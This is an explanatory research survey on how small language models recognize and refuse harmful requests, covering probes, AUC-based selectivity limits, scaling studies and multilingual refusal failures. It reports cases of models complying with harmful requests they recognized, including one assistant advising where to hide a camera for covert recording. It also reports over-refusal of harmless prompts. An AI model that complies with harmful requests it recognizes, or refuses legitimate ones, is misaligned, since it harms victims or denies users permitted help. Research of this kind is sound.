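# Harm recognition and safe behavior in small language models

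## Recognizing a harm, refusing it, and how small models are made

Small language models can run on a laptop or phone instead of in a data center. By a generous definition, they have up to about 9 billion weights, the adjustable numbers set during training; phones usually run models with 1 to 4 billion. Developers put most small models through safety training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests and answer the rest. This involves both harm recognition, which is telling harmful inputs from harmless ones, and refusal, which is declining to do what the user wants. Anyone can see a refusal on the screen, but researchers have to infer recognition, and either may occur without the other.

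### One request, four outcomes

Suppose someone in a London office types, "Write a welcome message for our new colleague from Singapore, and call him a sinkie in every line." *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) describes "sinkie", a word from Singlish, the English creole of Singapore, as a self-derogatory term for Singaporeans. A Singaporean can use it to joke about himself, but it is an insult when strangers use it in every line of a message on his first day. The harm lies entirely in that word, since the same request with "foodie" in its place would be fine. Foo and Khoo, who built a moderation tool for Singlish at Singapore's government technology agency, think Western-centric models are unlikely to interpret such vocabulary correctly unless they have been trained on it.

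A model that has learned the word may recognize the insult and decline, or recognize it and write the message anyway. A model that has not learned the word may take it for a nickname, or read it literally as something to do with sinks, and write the message. *Far Out* (2026), an evaluation of language models on Indian and Australian slang, lists literal reading as one of five kinds of error. A model may also miss the insult but still decline because it refuses any message that singles out a person by nationality, including one that uses "foodie" instead.

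In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) counted how often each of these outcomes occurs. They gave multimodal assistants 2,902 harmful requests, each paired with a short video filmed from the user's point of view, and recorded whether the assistants refused. Separately, they asked the assistants what the user meant to do and what harm could follow. The table gives the results for three small models that received the request as audio and answered in text.

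| Outcome | Name in Han and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized, refused | Ideal Guard | 7.2% | 30.0% | 13.9% |
| Recognized, answered | Alignment Gap | 24.0% | 17.7% | 33.0% |
| Unrecognized, answered | Comprehension Gap | 62.6% | 36.7% | 43.6% |
| Unrecognized, refused | Reflexive Refusal | 6.2% | 15.6% | 9.5% |

In nearly three quarters of the 3-billion-parameter model's unsafe answers, the model had not recognized the harm. The test for recognition was strict, however. A model had to name the intended action correctly and score at least 3 out of 5 on identifying the harm, so one that misidentified the action but identified the harm still failed. Misidentified actions cannot explain most of the 3-billion-parameter model's result, since it named the action correctly 75.3% of the time and the harm only 37.4%.

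Nobody could have filled in the two middle rows without the extra questions, because the welcome message reads the same whether or not the model recognized the word "sinkie". *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) calls the two failures "observationally indistinguishable". They still need different repairs. One repair has to teach the model the word, and the other has to get the model to act on information it already has. In an example from Han and colleagues, questioning distinguished the two failures. Google's Gemini and Qwen2.5-Omni both helped with a request to secretly record another person. Gemini proposed hiding the camera "among the potted plants", even though it correctly identified the intent, the victim and the loss of privacy. Qwen2.5-Omni failed the questions.

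Refusals are just as ambiguous. Baichuan, another model in the same test, briefly refused the recording request and then judged it harmless when asked. Models also sometimes appear safe only because they are confused. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026) had five models, most of them large, explain Bangla insults and counted how often each model repeated the insult in its answer. When the researchers put spaces inside the words, repetition fell from 92.8% to 68.7%. On inspection, this was because the models could no longer parse the text, not because they had become more careful.

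### Three ways to measure recognition

The simplest way to test whether a model recognizes a harm is to ask it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to requests, as they describe in a post of the same title. Han and colleagues used a more detailed questionnaire, which asked for the affected party, the mechanism and the consequence. They had GPT-4.1 grade the replies against reference answers.

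Asking a model about harm does not work if the model refuses to answer. Some of the open-weight models that Habib and colleagues tested declined to rate how offensive an insult was and returned nothing, which does not show that they failed to recognize it. A question about harm also draws attention to harm, so a model may identify a harm when asked even if that harm played no part in its ordinary answer. The models that did reply marked 89.1% of the Bangla terms as offensive, but this is weak evidence of competence because every term on the list was an insult, and a model that marked everything as offensive would have scored 100%.

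A second way skips the model's answer and reads its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes while processing a prompt. In the version that Aziz and colleagues use on models of 7 to 9 billion weights, the researcher averages the activations at the last token (the last word or word fragment) over many harmful prompts, giving μ_H, and over many harmless ones, giving μ_N. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

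v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

A new prompt x with activations h(x) then gets the score s(x) = h(x) · v, which is higher the further the activations lie toward the harmful side. Adding a cutoff turns the score into a simple classifier. Computing the score doesn't require the model to generate any text, so a refusal cannot prevent the measurement.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers on the activations of several models, including the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. One classifier was 99.6% accurate on held-out prompts from the collections it had trained on, but it caught only 29.5% and 34.2% of the harmful prompts in two unseen collections. The researchers also rewrote harmful requests by changing only the dangerous part, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Classifiers built on the same model correctly passed at most 37%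 of these rewrites as harmless. The classifiers had largely learned the phrasing of harmful requests, along with certain trigger words, and a simple word-counting method did almost as well on familiar data.

Measures based on activations can also confuse recognizing harm with preparing to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for the two. Pushing a harmless prompt along the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgment of whether the prompt could cause harm, while pushing it along the refusal direction mostly produced refusals without changing that judgment. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) take the words a model is most likely to produce just before its answer begins and count those on a list of 170 safety words, which covers refusal as well as risk and illegality. On a copy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with its refusal direction removed,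 their measure did little better than chance. They interpret this as lost recognition, but the drop may partly reflect the missing refusal words. Even a measure that isolates recognition shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the behavior changes.

The third method is to include contrast cases in the test material. A contrast case is a harmless case that shares words or form with a harmful one, so a model that relies on vocabulary will treat both alike. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, reprint pairs from HateCheck, a public test suite for hate speech. One pairs "We fought hard for queer rights" with a sentence that uses "queer" as an attack. Contrast cases can also come from dialects. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*,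 cite a Singlish phrase about jumping down the MRT track (the MRT is Singapore's metro), which local people use to vent frustration. Most of the moderation systems they tested flagged it as self-harm. Researchers can combine contrast cases with either of the other methods, as Prosvirnin and colleagues do by using harmless prompts that all sound alarming.

Contrast cases cover only the harms that people have written them for. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public set for grooming, coercion or scams in any language, and they explain that one would be hard to build because the same words can be harmful or harmless depending on the context. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is a warning sign from an unknown adult, but not from an older brother planning a surprise. Their experiment compares hateful statements with harmless look-alikes that are not matched one to one, so some of the difference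 in scores may come from topic. Labels can also be unreliable. In the French portion, native speakers judged 55% of the "harmless" cases to be hateful.

### AUC, with five cases

Most of these methods end in a score, and a score needs a summary that does not depend on where someone happened to put the cutoff. The usual choice is AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Here are five invented cases with invented scores:

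| Case | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome message calling a colleague an idiot | harmful | 0.9 |
| Welcome message calling a colleague a sinkie | harmful | 0.4 |
| "I could jump down the MRT track, this queue is so long" | harmless | 0.6 |
| A Singaporean wants a joke about "us sinkies" | harmless | 0.2 |
| A noodle recipe | harmless | 0.1 |

Two harmful and three harmless cases make six pairs. The "idiot" message outscores all three harmless cases. The "sinkie" message outscores the joke and the recipe but loses to the complaint about the queue. That is five pairs out of six in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

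Halving every score leaves the order and the AUC unchanged, but a filter that flags everything above 0.5 goes from catching one harmful case to catching none. Fixed-cutoff results such as those of Wang and colleagues therefore don't show why a classifier catches only 29.5% of an unfamiliar harmful collection. It may have lost the ability to rank harmful cases above harmless ones, or its scores may only have fallen below the old cutoff, which is much easier to fix.

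### Fitting a model onto a phone

Limited memory forces most of the compromises. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits (2 bytes), so a model with 3 billion weights takes about 6 GB. On a phone, the model has to share memory with the operating system and every open app, and it needs more memory for the conversation. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes about 1.5 GB.

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits. It requires no retraining, but it rounds every weight, which could in principle damage recognition, refusal or both. Prosvirnin and colleagues compare models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight.

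Distillation makes a small model good for its size. Developers train a smaller student model on the outputs of a larger teacher model, so the student can imitate worked answers instead of learning everything from raw text. Distillation is also used outside chatbots. Foo and Khoo mention that Perspective API, a widely used service for scoring toxic comments, distills multilingual models into smaller networks for single languages. The drawback for safety is that the student can learn the wording of a refusal without learning what was wrong with the request.

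A guard model is a separate model trained to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard, an early and widely copied example, sorts text into risk categories defined in its prompt. The 13 moderation systems that Chua and colleagues tested include open models ranging from half a billion to 20 billion weights. Size matters on a phone because a guard with 0.6 billion weights takes 1.2 GB of memory at 16 bits, while one with 8 billion takes 16 GB, more than twice as much as the 3-billion-weight model it is meant to protect.

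### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

Two questions bear on how far safe behavior depends on recognition. The first is whether recognition is necessary, or whether a model can behave safely toward a harm it does not recognize. The second is whether recognizing a harm is sufficient for a model to refuse it.

Han and colleagues provide early evidence on whether recognizing a harm is necessary or sufficient for refusing it. Pooled over nine models, some of them large, the assistants refused 50.2% of the requests they recognized as harmful and 24.4% of those they did not. Recognition roughly doubled the refusal rate, but the assistants still answered about half of the requests they recognized as harmful, which is strong evidence against sufficiency. The 24.4% could reflect safety without recognition, but because all 2,902 requests were harmful, it could equally come from models that refuse a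 quarter of all requests. A fair test has to measure selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones, in percentage points, which is zero for a model that refuses everything.

Researchers and developers tend toward four views of how recognizing harm relates to safe behavior. The first is that a model can behave safely only to the extent that it recognizes harm, because it cannot treat harmful and harmless requests differently if it cannot tell them apart. The second, which Aziz and colleagues argue for low-resource languages (those with little text available for training), is that models often recognize the harm but fail to act on it. The third is that a small model's ignorance keeps it safe, since a model that does not understand a dangerous request, or lacks the knowledge to fulfill it, can give little harmful help. The fourth is that the model need not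 recognize harm if a separate detector does.

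## The view that recognition limits safe behavior

A model can be safe without recognizing harm if it refuses every request, but a useful model has to refuse selectively, which requires recognizing harm as well as learning to refuse. If a model treats "sinkie" and "foodie" as interchangeable nicknames, safety training can change how often it refuses to write a welcome message using either word. But the training can't make it refuse one and accept the other unless it also teaches the model that the words differ.

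Refusing often is a poor substitute for recognizing harm. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found almost no correlation (r = −0.03) between how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it complies with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. If every response short of compliance counts as a refusal, its selectivity (the gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts) was about 48 points.

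On an easy test set, a model may be able to tell harmful cases from harmless ones by detecting something that tends to accompany harm, such as the word "bomb", rather than the harm itself. The argument applies in full only to contrast cases, which remove such shortcuts.

### How AUC caps selectivity

The argument becomes exact for a model that scores each request for harmfulness and refuses everything above a cutoff. With a very high cutoff, it refuses nothing. As the cutoff falls, it refuses more requests, both harmful and harmless, until it refuses everything. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the refusal rate on harmful requests (y) against the rate on harmless ones (x) for every cutoff. The curve runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the area under it is the AUC. Selectivity at any cutoff is y − x, the height of the curve above the diagonal.

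The derivation assumes only that the curve is concave, meaning that it never falls below a straight line drawn between two of its points. ROC curves are concave when requests with higher scores are always at least as likely to be harmful as requests with lower scores.

Let (x, y) be the point with the highest selectivity, S = y − x. Because the curve is concave, it lies on or above the straight line from (0, 0) to (x, y) and the straight line from (x, y) to (1, 1). The AUC is therefore at least the area under those two lines:

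AUC ≥ xy/2 + (1 − x)(1 + y)/2 = (1 + y − x)/2 = (1 + S)/2

Rearranging gives the limit:

S ≤ 2 × AUC − 1

A model reaches this limit if it scores some harmful requests above every harmless one and cannot distinguish the rest from harmless requests. If the first group is 46% of harmful requests and the second is 54%, the model's AUC is 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73, and its best selectivity is 46 points.

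Scores usually overlap more smoothly than that. If harmful and harmless scores follow two normal distributions (bell curves) of equal variance, with averages d standard deviations apart, then AUC = Φ(d/√2) and the best selectivity is 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. This gives tighter values:

| AUC | Limit for any concave curve | Best selectivity with two equal normal distributions |
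|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 8 points | about 6 points |
| 0.73 | 46 points | about 34 points |
| 0.97 | 94 points | about 82 points |

At an AUC of 0.54, no cutoff makes the model usefully selective. The same limit applies to guard models, whose AUC varies by language.

Concavity can fail if the model scores some harmful requests below ordinary ones, as it could if unfamiliar insults looked like terms of affection. Suppose 54% of harmful requests score above every harmless one and 46% score below them all. The AUC is still 0.54, but a cutoff between the top group and the rest gives a selectivity of 54 points. A model with a low AUC on a mixed collection of harms may therefore still recognize some of them well.

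The limit also applies to a particular score, and another way of reading the same model may yield a better score. *RISA* (2026) trained a classifier on the activations of the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5. With 119 training prompts, the classifier had an AUC of 0.91. It caught 85% of harmful prompts and flagged 21% of harmless but sensitive ones, a selectivity of 64 points. With 1,188 training prompts and the same model, its AUC was 0.98 and its selectivity was 86 points (96% minus 10%), close to the 85 expected from the normal distributions. *False Sense of Security* showed that such classifiers can do much worse on unfamiliar collections of prompts, so the AUC of 0.98 may not carry over to new kinds of harm.

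A model may use its knowledge of harm less fully when it decides whether to refuse a request than when it judges whether the request is harmful. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) altered harm-related activations in the open model OLMo-3 and measured the effect on its refusals and on its verdicts about harm. The effect on refusals leveled off at about 0.25 on the paper's scale, while the effect on verdicts reached 0.66. Aziz and colleagues argue that something similar happens in low-resource languages. In such cases, the weak connection between recognition and refusal limits safe behavior, and developers could strengthen it without teaching the model anything new about harm.

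### Why a small model might recognize less

A model has to store any fact that it cannot work out from other facts. It cannot tell from the spelling of "sinkie" that the word is an insult, and much specialist knowledge about dangers is equally arbitrary. How much a model can store depends on its size. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates from controlled training runs that a model can hold about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights would hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A model with 3 billion weights would hold 6 billion bits. These figures assume that the model sees each fact about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, capacity falls to about 1 bit per weight, according to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026).

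A small model has plenty of capacity to store a glossary of insults. At a generous 1,000 bits per term, 10,000 terms would take 10 million bits, less than 0.2% of a 3-billion-weight model's capacity. But the glossary competes for that capacity with everything else in the training text.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, showed that a model can learn almost nothing from material that makes up too small a share of its training text. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall each person's birth date, employer and other details. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million weights recalled almost none of these details, even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million weights, trained on a larger set of biographies, recalled almost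 nothing when they made up 30% of the text but about 80% of the details when they made up 40%. Similar jumps appeared in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights.

Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, because training favors whatever reduces total prediction error most for the space it takes. The model learns common language patterns first, and it learns rare facts only if it is large enough to have space left or the facts come up often enough. A larger model may therefore have learned a rare insult that a smaller one, trained on the same text, has not learned at all. The experiment tested exact recall of details such as birth dates, which is harder than recognizing that a word is an insult. The small models learned more when the researchers repeated fewer biographies more often or restated them compactly, and these remedies may still work for insults.

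Evidence from released models points the same way. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, on 1,400 factual questions grouped into seven tiers of obscurity. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. The third tier contains facts that a 32-billion-weight model knew and a 7.6-billion-weight model did not. On that tier, models below 1 billion weights scored near zero, while the largest reached 97%.

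Li also compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Reasoning ability per weight has risen quickly in recent years, but Li found no detectable rise in rare-fact knowledge at a given size. If that holds for harms, a newer phone model will reason better than an older one about the harms it knows, but it won't know many more obscure ones. However, Li's questions covered topics such as founding years and computer scientists, and nobody has run the same test on slurs or laboratory hazards. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to expect a similar result, since it lists niche expertise, low-resource languages and little-documented cultural facts among the knowledge that models retain least reliably.

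A model's knowledge of rare facts and words depends on its training data as well as its size. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that capacity for facts grows in proportion to model size, but suggested showing models rare facts more often as a possible remedy. In *LongTail-Swap* (2025), models trained on 100 million words handled rare words better than models of the same size trained on 10 million. The advantage held even for words that appeared equally often in both collections, presumably because the larger collection taught the models more about the surrounding language.

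### Moral self-correction at different sizes

Recognizing a stereotype requires understanding an abstract concept as well as knowing vocabulary, and early work suggested that small models lacked that understanding. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) gave Anthropic models of 810 million to 175 billion weights questions that invite stereotyping. In one, a grandson and grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text gives no clue, so the correct answer is that it can't be determined. The researchers then repeated the questions with an instruction to avoid stereotypes. They concluded that the ability to improve on request, which they call moral self-correction, appears at 22 billion weights. They argue that it requires both the ability to follow instructions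 and learned concepts such as bias and discrimination.

In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) found moral self-correction in Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion weights. If the concepts it depends on required 22 billion, no phone model would have them. A 1-billion-weight model did worse with the instruction than without it. Two smaller models, with 355 and 774 million weights, could not keep to the answer format, so we can't tell from their failure whether they had the concepts. On one of the two tests, Phi-3 beat Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion weights, which the researchers credit to its safety training. They had no single model family covering the whole range of sizes, so their 3.8-billion threshold may reflect Phi-3's training as much as its size.

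Liu and colleagues also varied the wording of the instruction. The most abstract wording was "not biased", a more specific one mentioned gender stereotypes about occupations, and the last told the model to use "they". The smaller models did better when the instruction mentioned stereotypes, while the 70-billion-weight model barely changed, which suggests that small models have a weaker grasp of the abstract norm. Every model of at least 3.8 billion weights scored perfectly when told to use "they", but following that instruction requires no concept of bias.

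Later work casts doubt on self-correction as a sign of recognition at any size. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, traced self-correction to shortcuts in how the training examples are phrased. They found that these shortcuts make it harder to train a model to correct its answers and diagnose what was wrong with them at the same time. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) likewise concludes that models are not "morally sensitive". The drop from 22 to 3.8 billion weights is better evidence that training can change the size at which self-correction appears than that recognition begins at either size.

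### Are larger models safer?

If small size limits recognition and recognition limits safety, larger models in the same series should answer fewer harmful requests. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion weights, and two larger models for comparison. They mainly studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, but they also asked all 70 of their harmful questions directly. When asked directly, 22 of the 59 models gave harmful answers more than half the time.

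The table shows the share of direct requests that got a harmful answer in each of six model series (M and B stand for millions and billions of weights).

| Series | Harmful answers, from smaller to larger models |
|---|---|
| StableLM 2 | 1.6B: 75.7% and 61.4% (two versions); 12B: 18.6% |
| PhoneLM | 0.5B: 55.7%; 1.5B: 34.3% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 35.7%; 1.7B: 24.3%; 4B: 22.9%; 14B: 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 12.9%; 3B: 14.3% |
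| Llama 3.2 | 1B: 21.4%; 3B: 27.1% |
| SmolLM | 135M: 48.6%; 360M: 68.6%; 1.7B: 71.4% |

StableLM fits the prediction very well and Qwen3 fits it modestly, with most of the improvement below 2 billion weights. Qwen2.5 shows little change. The difference for Llama is only four questions, and SmolLM shows the opposite of what was predicted.

Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025) report more reassuring results in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*. They tested 13 models with fewer than 4 billion weights. Those from the Llama, Phi, MiniCPM and Qwen series generally answered about 10% or fewer of direct harmful requests, and the 1.5- and 3-billion-weight Qwen models differed little. Across all the models, safety rose slightly with size, but the researchers do not consider size the main factor.

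Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Ten of the 13 models that Yi and colleagues tested belong to the four series that did well. The TinyLlama, H2O-Danube and SmolLM families account for 13 of the 22 worst models in the larger study. Yi and colleagues tested only one model from these families, a TinyLlama, and it also did badly in their tests.

Model choice cannot fully explain the gap between the studies, because models that appear in both also look worse in the larger one. In that study, the Llama 3.2, Phi-3, Qwen2.5 and standard MiniCPM models gave harmful answers to roughly 13% to 27% of requests. Wang, He and colleagues spread their 70 questions evenly over 14 categories drawn from developers' usage policies, including political lobbying, legal opinions and financial advice, which a model may not treat as harmful. The five prompt sets in the other study focus more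 on blatant requests, such as how to make a bomb. But Wang, He and colleagues report consistent results on five further prompt sets, so the models used to judge the answers may matter as well. One study used a 13-billion-weight classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark, and the other used Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion weights. Separating the effects of prompts and judges would require both judges' verdicts on the same answers.

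Neither set of figures measures selectivity. Yi and colleagues took 200 harmful questions from XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution, and left out its safe ones. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) reports that a model with only 28 million weights explicitly refused 31 of 80 prompts that it should not have answered. This result also lacks a comparison with safe prompts, so the refusals could reflect crude recognition of harm or a general tendency to refuse.

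Larger commercial models are usually safer than smaller ones, though most commercial models are much too large for a phone. Phare, a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, tests, for example, whether a model encourages a user who is proud of eating under 1,000 calories a day. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) found that the rate of safe responses ranged from 70% to nearly 100% across 17 models. OpenAI's and Google's smaller models did worse than their larger ones, but Anthropic's and Mistral's smaller models did about as well or better. Berenstein (2025) covered more models in *Phare LLM benchmark V2* and found that larger ones were better at resisting harmful content. The difference was statistically significant, though it has narrowed. Giskard's *In-depth Analysis*, which covers more than 50 models, also calls larger ones "generally safer", except on requests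 disguised by encoding. However, Berenstein found no relation between a model's size and whether it recognizes bias in its own output, so the advantage of large models need not come from better recognition.

Models of similar size can differ more in safety than models of very different sizes. In the study by Wang, He and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2 gave harmful answers to 10.0% of direct requests, while the 1.6-billion-weight StableLM 2 did so for 75.7%. Training must account for most of that 66-point gap, but it could do so by improving either recognition of harm or refusal. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, gave fewer harmful answers (a rank correlation of −0.71), and so did models trained on more text (−0.49). Both correlations fit the view that recognition limits safety, since a well-trained small model may recognize more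 harms than a poorly trained one. They would also appear if developers who spend more on general training also spend more on safety training.

A cleaner comparison is between two versions of the 2-billion-weight MiniCPM, one of which had an extra round of training on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimization. Harmful answers rose from 18.6% to 45.7% after this training. The training probably did not remove the model's ability to recognize harm. Wang, He and colleagues suggest that the answer pairs rewarded helpfulness too much, and they note that models trained this way often start to refuse and then comply. However, the same kind of training left the rate for the 1.8-billion-weight H2O-Danube almost unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

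Han and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Omni can be used to estimate roughly how much of the benefit of size comes from better recognition. The model with 3 billion weights recognized 31.2% of harmful requests and refused 13.4%, while the one with 7 billion recognized 46.9% and refused 23.4%. The smaller model refused 23% of the requests it recognized and 9% of those it did not. If the larger one had kept those two rates, its better recognition would have raised refusals only to about 15.6%. Better recognition thus explains about 2 of the 10 points, and the rest came from refusing more often whether or not the model recognized the harm. The estimate may be too low, because Han and colleagues counted partial recognition as none in their strict test.

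## The view that models recognize the harm and fail to act on it

Better recognition explained only a small part of the larger Qwen2.5-Omni model's extra refusals. The second view goes further, holding that models often have the information they need but fail to turn recognition of a harm into a refusal. Aziz and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view, using languages in which models answer harmful requests that they would refuse in English.

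They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages, which they sorted by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Ten high-resource languages, including English, Russian and Japanese, each make up more than 1% of the archive. Six low-resource languages (Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba) each make up less than 0.1%, and seven languages fall in between. Every language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, machine-translated from the same English originals. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each model refused.

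| Languages | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 85.6% | 94.5% | 83.5% | 87.9% |
| Medium-resource | 74.4% | 92.5% | 69.8% | 78.9% |
| Low-resource | 28.8% | 70.3% | 32.5% | 43.9% |

Refusals of harmless prompts rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to about 10% in low-resource ones, and average selectivity fell from 87 points to 34. GPT-4o-mini labeled the refusals, and human reviewers agreed with 92.5% of the 600 low-resource labels they checked. Most of the errors were answers mislabeled as refusals, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower.

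### Harm scores where refusal fails

To test whether the models had failed to recognize the harm, Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction (the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts) using only the ten high-resource languages. They then scored prompts in the other languages, including Swahili and Khmer, by how far their activations lay along this direction.

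The scores still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the weakest low-resource results. The model refused few harmful prompts in several of the languages with high AUCs.

An AUC of 0.85 allows a selectivity of at most 70 points, by the limit from the previous section (2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70). If the scores follow two normal distributions with equal variance, the best cutoff gives about 54 points. The unmodified models average 34 points in low-resource languages, so some of the shortfall must arise after the models recognize the harm.

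The limit also gives the lowest AUC at which a model could reach its selectivity. Qwen's 15 points require an AUC of only 0.58, and Llama's 27 points require 0.63. Both models could be much more selective with the information they have. Gemma's 60 points require 0.80, so it has less room to improve without better recognition.

### Lower scores and a misplaced cutoff

Although the ranking survives, the scores themselves are lower. Suppose that harmful prompts in English score around 8, harmless ones score around 2, and the model tends to refuse above 5. If harmful prompts in Swahili score around 4 and harmless ones around 1, the model can rank them perfectly and still refuse none of them. (These numbers are invented, but all three models showed a downward shift.)

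Aziz and colleagues tested this account by adding increasing amounts of the harmfulness direction to the activations. Refusals of harmful prompts rose in both high- and low-resource languages, but they peaked at a larger amount in low-resource languages.

A score could shrink because the activations are weaker overall or because they point partly in another direction, which is likely when the direction used for scoring comes from other languages. Aziz and colleagues measured the shift without separating these causes. A model that only partly understands a Khmer request may also recognize only some of the harm, which would lower the score. The shift could therefore reflect some loss of recognition.

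Whatever the cause, a few examples can correct much of the problem. The researchers kept the direction and used a few labeled prompts to choose a new cutoff for each language. One or two harmful prompts and as many harmless ones often improved the classification. Computing a new direction from the same examples usually worked less well. A random direction with a cutoff tuned on those examples also did worse, so the improvement did not come from tuning the cutoff alone.

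They then built a fix that leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small classifier scores each prompt along ten directions drawn from the high-resource languages. If the classifier labels the prompt harmful, the method adds the harmfulness direction, which pushes the model toward refusing; otherwise, it weakens that direction. The researchers compared this with CAST and AdaSteer, two earlier methods that also adjust activations according to the prompt. In the main comparison, each method used the same high-resource data plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The table shows selectivity in points, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

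| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| New method, high-resource data only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| New method, with 32 + 32 examples | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| CAST, with 32 + 32 examples | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, with 32 + 32 examples | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |

With the target-language examples, the new method raised refusals of harmful prompts from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test hardly changed. Without those examples, the method made Llama less selective in its refusals than before.

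The gain of about 20 points over the unmodified models is more informative than the comparison with CAST and AdaSteer, which are weaker baselines than they may seem. CAST did no better on average than the unmodified models, and AdaSteer refused more than half of the harmless prompts. AdaSteer averaged about 29 points with its developers' own training data, so its average of 6.8 with the shared data partly reflects how badly it adapted to that data.

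### The rival explanation: harmful and harmless prompts overlap

Other researchers think that models understand these languages less well, so harmful and harmless prompts have similar representations inside the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, studied the same three models in 14 languages, using the dataset that Aziz and colleagues later extended. They found that the direction controlling refusal is nearly the same in every language, so a direction computed from English prompts also changes refusals in Thai or Arabic. If the languages share a refusal mechanism, the failure must come from how the model sorts prompts. Harmful and harmless prompts form two distinct clusters in English but less distinct ones in other languages, where the harmful prompts that the model answers lie between the clusters. The researchers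 take this as a sign that the model "struggles to decisively classify them".

To measure this, they used the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the other one. A score of 1 means two tight, distant clusters, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. Here are their results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Language | Harmful prompts answered | Silhouette score |
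|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

The explanation fits English but not Yoruba. The Yoruba clusters have a better silhouette score than the German ones, yet Llama answered more than 20 times as many harmful prompts in Yoruba as in German. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to tightly packed Yoruba prompts, which raise the score even when the clusters are poorly separated. They may be right, but then the silhouette score can't show that overlap causes the failures. The score also reflects every way prompts differ, including topic and length. AUC depends only on positions along one direction, so it can be high even when the clusters are poorly separated.

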